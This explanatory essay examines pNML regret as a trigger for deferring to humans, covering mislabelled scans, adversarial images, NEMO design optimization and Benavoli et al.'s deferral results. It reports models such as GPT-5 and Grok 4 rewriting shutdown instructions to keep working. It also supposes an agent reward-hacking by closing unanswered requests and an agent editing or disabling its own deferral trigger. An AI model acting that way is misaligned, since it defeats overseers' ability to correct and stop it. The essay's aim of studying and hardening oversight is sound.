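Suppose the radiologist who labelled a hospital's training scans did not recognize a certain kind of hairline fracture and marked all 1,000 examples "no finding". If the model treats these scans alike, they are equivalent to 1,000 coin tosses that all landed the same way. On the next such scan, pNML gives "no finding" a probability of 1,001/1,002, with a regret of 0.0014 bits, the same regret as if all 1,000 labels had been correct.

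Ensembles and Bayesian methods do no better, since they learn from the same labels. All five networks in an ensemble would predict "no finding", and a Bayesian model with a uniform prior would give that label exactly the same probability as pNML does.

Random errors are easier to notice. Bibas and colleagues randomized a share of the CIFAR-10 training labels, trained a WideResNet until it fitted every label, and computed the average regret on the test images.

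| Random training labels | Test accuracy | Regret, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 49% |
| 20% | 72% | 81% |
| 40% | 46% | 86% |
| 80% | 15% | 90% |
| 100% | 9% | 89% |

Randomizing the first 20% of labels raised the regret sharply. Randomizing more labels hardly changed it, although accuracy fell from 72% to 9%. A developer could detect that many labels are random by comparing the regret with that of a network trained on clean labels, but could not tell how bad the problem was.

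The rise probably comes from memorization, since a network that has memorized thousands of arbitrary labels can easily learn one more. A model too simple to memorize, such as the coin, would not show this rise. The fracture labels are wrong but consistent, so a network can learn them as a rule, and the experiment gives no reason to expect high regret on those scans.

### Inputs chosen to fool the model

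An attacker can compute how each pixel affects a model's loss, then shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Bibas and colleagues did this to 500 CIFAR-10 images, using one network to find the changes and another to classify the altered images. The weakest attack lowered accuracy from 92% to 88%, and the average regret fell from 15% of its maximum to 13%. Under the strongest attack, accuracy fell to 26%, but the average regret rose only to 33% of its maximum.

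The regret separated these images from ordinary ones much less clearly than it separated photographs of house numbers. On one measure of the distance between two sets of scores, images from the strongest attack were 0.67 from ordinary images, while the house numbers were 2.95 away. The attack also was not designed to keep the regret low. An attacker who knew about the trigger could search for changes that produce both a wrong label and a low score.

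Bibas later built a defence that applies the pNML idea to the image instead of the weights. For each possible label, it shifts the pixels slightly to make that label more probable, records the label's new probability, and divides it by the sum of the new probabilities for all labels. The attacker has usually already moved the image close to a peak in the wrong label's probability, so another shift towards that label adds little, while a shift towards the true label can raise its probability much more.

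Bibas added this step to networks already trained on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the most damaging attack rose from 63.1% to 67.3%, while accuracy on untouched images fell from 89.7% to 88.1%. On ImageNet, the number of correct labels under attack rose from 16 to 19 out of 100.

Some of the attacks took the defence into account, but on CIFAR-10 the one designed around it did less damage than an ordinary attack. Bibas thinks this may be because the defended model is hard to optimize against. If so, a better-designed attack might do more damage. The defence also changes the predicted label, not the decision to defer, and Bibas leaves using regret to detect attacks for future work.

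### When an optimizer finds the model's errors

A model can receive misleading inputs even when no one is attacking it. To find a better material, engineers may train a network to predict how well a design will perform, then adjust the design to raise the prediction. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) explain in *Design-Bench* that this tends to produce designs that fool the network, much as adversarial images do. Staying close to known designs is safer, but the best designs usually lie at the edge of the data.

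A trigger that works well on average may not help. Suppose an optimizer searches a million designs, the network greatly overrates 10,000 of them, and a trigger catches 99.9% of those. Ten remain, and the optimizer is likely to choose one of them because their predicted scores are so high.

*Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Fu and Levine, 2021) uses pNML to make the predictions themselves more cautious. The method, NEMO, divides the possible scores into 20 or 40 bands and keeps one network for each band. At every step, it trains each network a little further on the data plus the current design, with the network's band as the design's label. It then combines the networks' probabilities as pNML does and changes the design to raise the average predicted score. Far from the data, the networks can fit almost any score, so the prediction spreads across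 the bands and moving the design there raises the average less.

Fu and Levine also state a theorem that, for scores from 0 to 1, the average prediction of exact pNML should differ from the genie's by at most 2√(Γ/2), where Γ is the regret in nats. At a regret of 0.5 nats, this limit is 1, which is the whole range of scores, so the bound is informative only at lower regrets.

It can fail even there. Suppose the family contains two models and the training data favour the first by 2.25 nats. For scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, the first model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.001 and 0.099, and the second gives 0.09, 0.01 and 0.9. Refitting selects the second model only when the assumed score is 0.5, so K = 0.9 + 0.01 + 0.099 = 1.009 and the bound is 0.13. But if the true score is 0.5, the genie's average is 0.905 and pNML's is 0.103. So a low regret does not guarantee that the two predictions are close.

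In practice, NEMO did well against ensembles. In a one-dimensional test, 32 networks trained on resampled data gave similar wrong values away from the data, while the pNML prediction there spread widely. Fu and Levine then had each method propose 128 designs per task. The table shows the scores of the best and the median design, averaged over 16 runs, for the four tasks that included an ensemble. Higher scores are better.

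| Task | Ensemble, best | NEMO, best | Ensemble, median | NEMO, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 88.0 | 127.0 | 48.7 | 66.4 |
| Fluorescent protein | 2.92 | 3.36 | 2.91 | 3.22 |
| Drug-like molecule | 6.53 | 6.68 | 6.41 | 5.81 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1,877 | 2,130 | 363 | 390 |

On the first two tasks, NEMO's lead for the best designs was much larger than the variation between runs, but on the other two it was not. A Bayesian method using a Gaussian process had a better median than NEMO on superconductors (72.4) and a slightly better best molecule (6.75), but did much worse on proteins. For superconductors, proteins and molecules, a second trained model supplied the "true" scores, so a high score could also mean that both models overrated the design.

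A later method, *RoMA* (2021), matched NEMO without using pNML. It makes the network's predictions smoother around each design. On a scale where the best design in the training data scores 1, RoMA's best designs averaged 1.71 over six tasks, compared with 1.69 for NEMO and 1.24 for plain optimization. The median designs averaged 1.10 for RoMA and 0.96 for NEMO, so a typical NEMO design was slightly worse than the best one in the training data. The NEMO figures came from Fu and Levine's paper, not a new run.

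The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) classes NEMO among ensemble methods because it combines several networks. The abstract of its published version calls the underlying problem "objective hacking (reward hacking)". A better estimate of uncertainty can help in these design tasks because the network is wrong about how a design will perform. It helps less when the network predicts its reward correctly but the reward itself is wrong.

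### A confident system with the wrong aim

Suppose a company rewards a customer-service agent for every request it closes. The agent learns that closing a request without answering it also earns the reward, and after thousands of examples it predicts the reward almost perfectly. Its low regret correctly reflects how well it predicts what will happen, but it has learned to pursue a goal the company didn't want.

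Five agents trained on the same reward would probably agree, and a Bayesian average over them would be just as confident. Disagreement could reveal the problem only if some had learned a different aim.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment in which language models worked through a series of tasks and received a warning that starting the next one would lead to their shutdown. Some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes rewrote or bypassed the shutdown instruction to keep working. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence, than when it was in the user's message. Bypassing a shutdown to finish a task takes skill, so a trigger based on unfamiliar inputs could easily miss it.

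### Uncertainty about what people want

Uncertainty can arguably protect against wrong aims if it is uncertainty about human preferences. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a user wants a folder deleted, in which case deleting it is worth 10 units, and a 40% chance that deleting it would do 20 units of harm. Deleting the folder has an expected value of −2, and leaving it alone has a value of 0. If the user always answers correctly, asking has an expected value of 6, because the agent gains 10 when the user says yes and loses nothing when the user says no.

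The case for asking is weaker if the user makes mistakes. With a 10% chance of a wrong answer either way, asking is worth 4.6, and it remains the best choice only while the chance that the user wants the folder deleted is between 18% and 95%. An agent that is 99% sure the user wants the folder deleted will delete it without asking, even if its confidence is misplaced.

Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their robot can act, do nothing or defer to a human, and its only goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, which it learns from the human's choices. A boundedly rational human sometimes picks the worse of two options, most often when they are close in value.

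| | Robot certain of the preferences | Robot uncertain of the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Boundedly rational human | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected value is at least that of acting and of doing nothing |

A robot must be uncertain to defer to a boundedly rational supervisor, but uncertainty alone is not enough. If asking questions has a downside, the robot defers even to a rational human only when it is uncertain and the expected benefit outweighs that downside.

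Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that used only a single best estimate of the preferences never deferred. Robots that used a Laplace approximation or either of two more accurate Bayesian methods sometimes deferred, and the three differed little. This favours Bayesian methods over pNML for deciding when to defer, since nobody appears to have tested pNML in such a game.

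The robot's uncertainty also depends on how people supply the data. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, with no option to say the two can't be compared. Benavoli and colleagues show that people forced to choose this way can appear irrational because they may choose differently the next time, which gives the robot less reason to defer to them.

The argument's most important assumption is that the robot's objective is already to satisfy human preferences. The customer-service agent is rewarded for closing requests, so it has no reason to ask, however unsure it is about what customers want.

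### Pressure on the trigger itself

Training can also teach a system to avoid deferring. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward for a task that appears finished, earns nothing for handing the task to a human, and loses 2 units when a reviewer notices a mistake. If reviewers notice one mistake in ten, even an action that is certain to be wrong earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 units on average, so the agent always does better by acting than by deferring.

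If the deferral trigger can block this reward, training on it favours any change that keeps the score below the threshold. The model could become more accurate, but it could also become more confident in its softmax outputs, which lowers the last-layer regret whether or not the answers improve. A Laplace approximation computed from the same network has a similar weakness. An ensemble may be harder to influence if its other members stay frozen during this training.

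An agent with enough access to a computer could also change the threshold or switch the trigger off, much as some models in the shutdown experiment rewrote the instruction that would have stopped them.

A fixed penalty for tampering may not prevent this, because a valuable enough task can outweigh any finite penalty. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task could justify evading one. They show that this solves the shutdown problem in theory, but note that such preferences are hard to learn from examples of human choices.

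### Checks outside the model

To find wrong labels, the hospital needs evidence that does not come from the original radiologist, such as later scans or surgical results. If 2% of all labels are wrong, checking the labels of 150 randomly chosen scans against this evidence has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. To check designs, engineers need to build and measure the ones the optimizer selected. Testing a random sample would not be enough, because the optimizer selects for the network's mistakes.

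An agent can be confident and have the wrong goal, so some limits should not depend on its uncertainty. For example, the operating system can block permanent deletion until a person approves it, whatever the score. That person should see the actual command and the list of affected files, because the agent's summary may leave out important details.

The trigger should run as a separate process whose code, threshold and logs the agent cannot change, and training should not reward a low score. The hospital can test the trigger with cases it ought to defer. If it normally defers 95% of knee X-rays and staff mix 20 knee X-rays into each day's scans, it should defer about 19 of them. It would defer fewer than 15 by chance only about once in 3,000 days, so if that happens, staff should look for a fault or tampering. If the agent might recognize the tests, the planted cases need to look like ordinary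 work.
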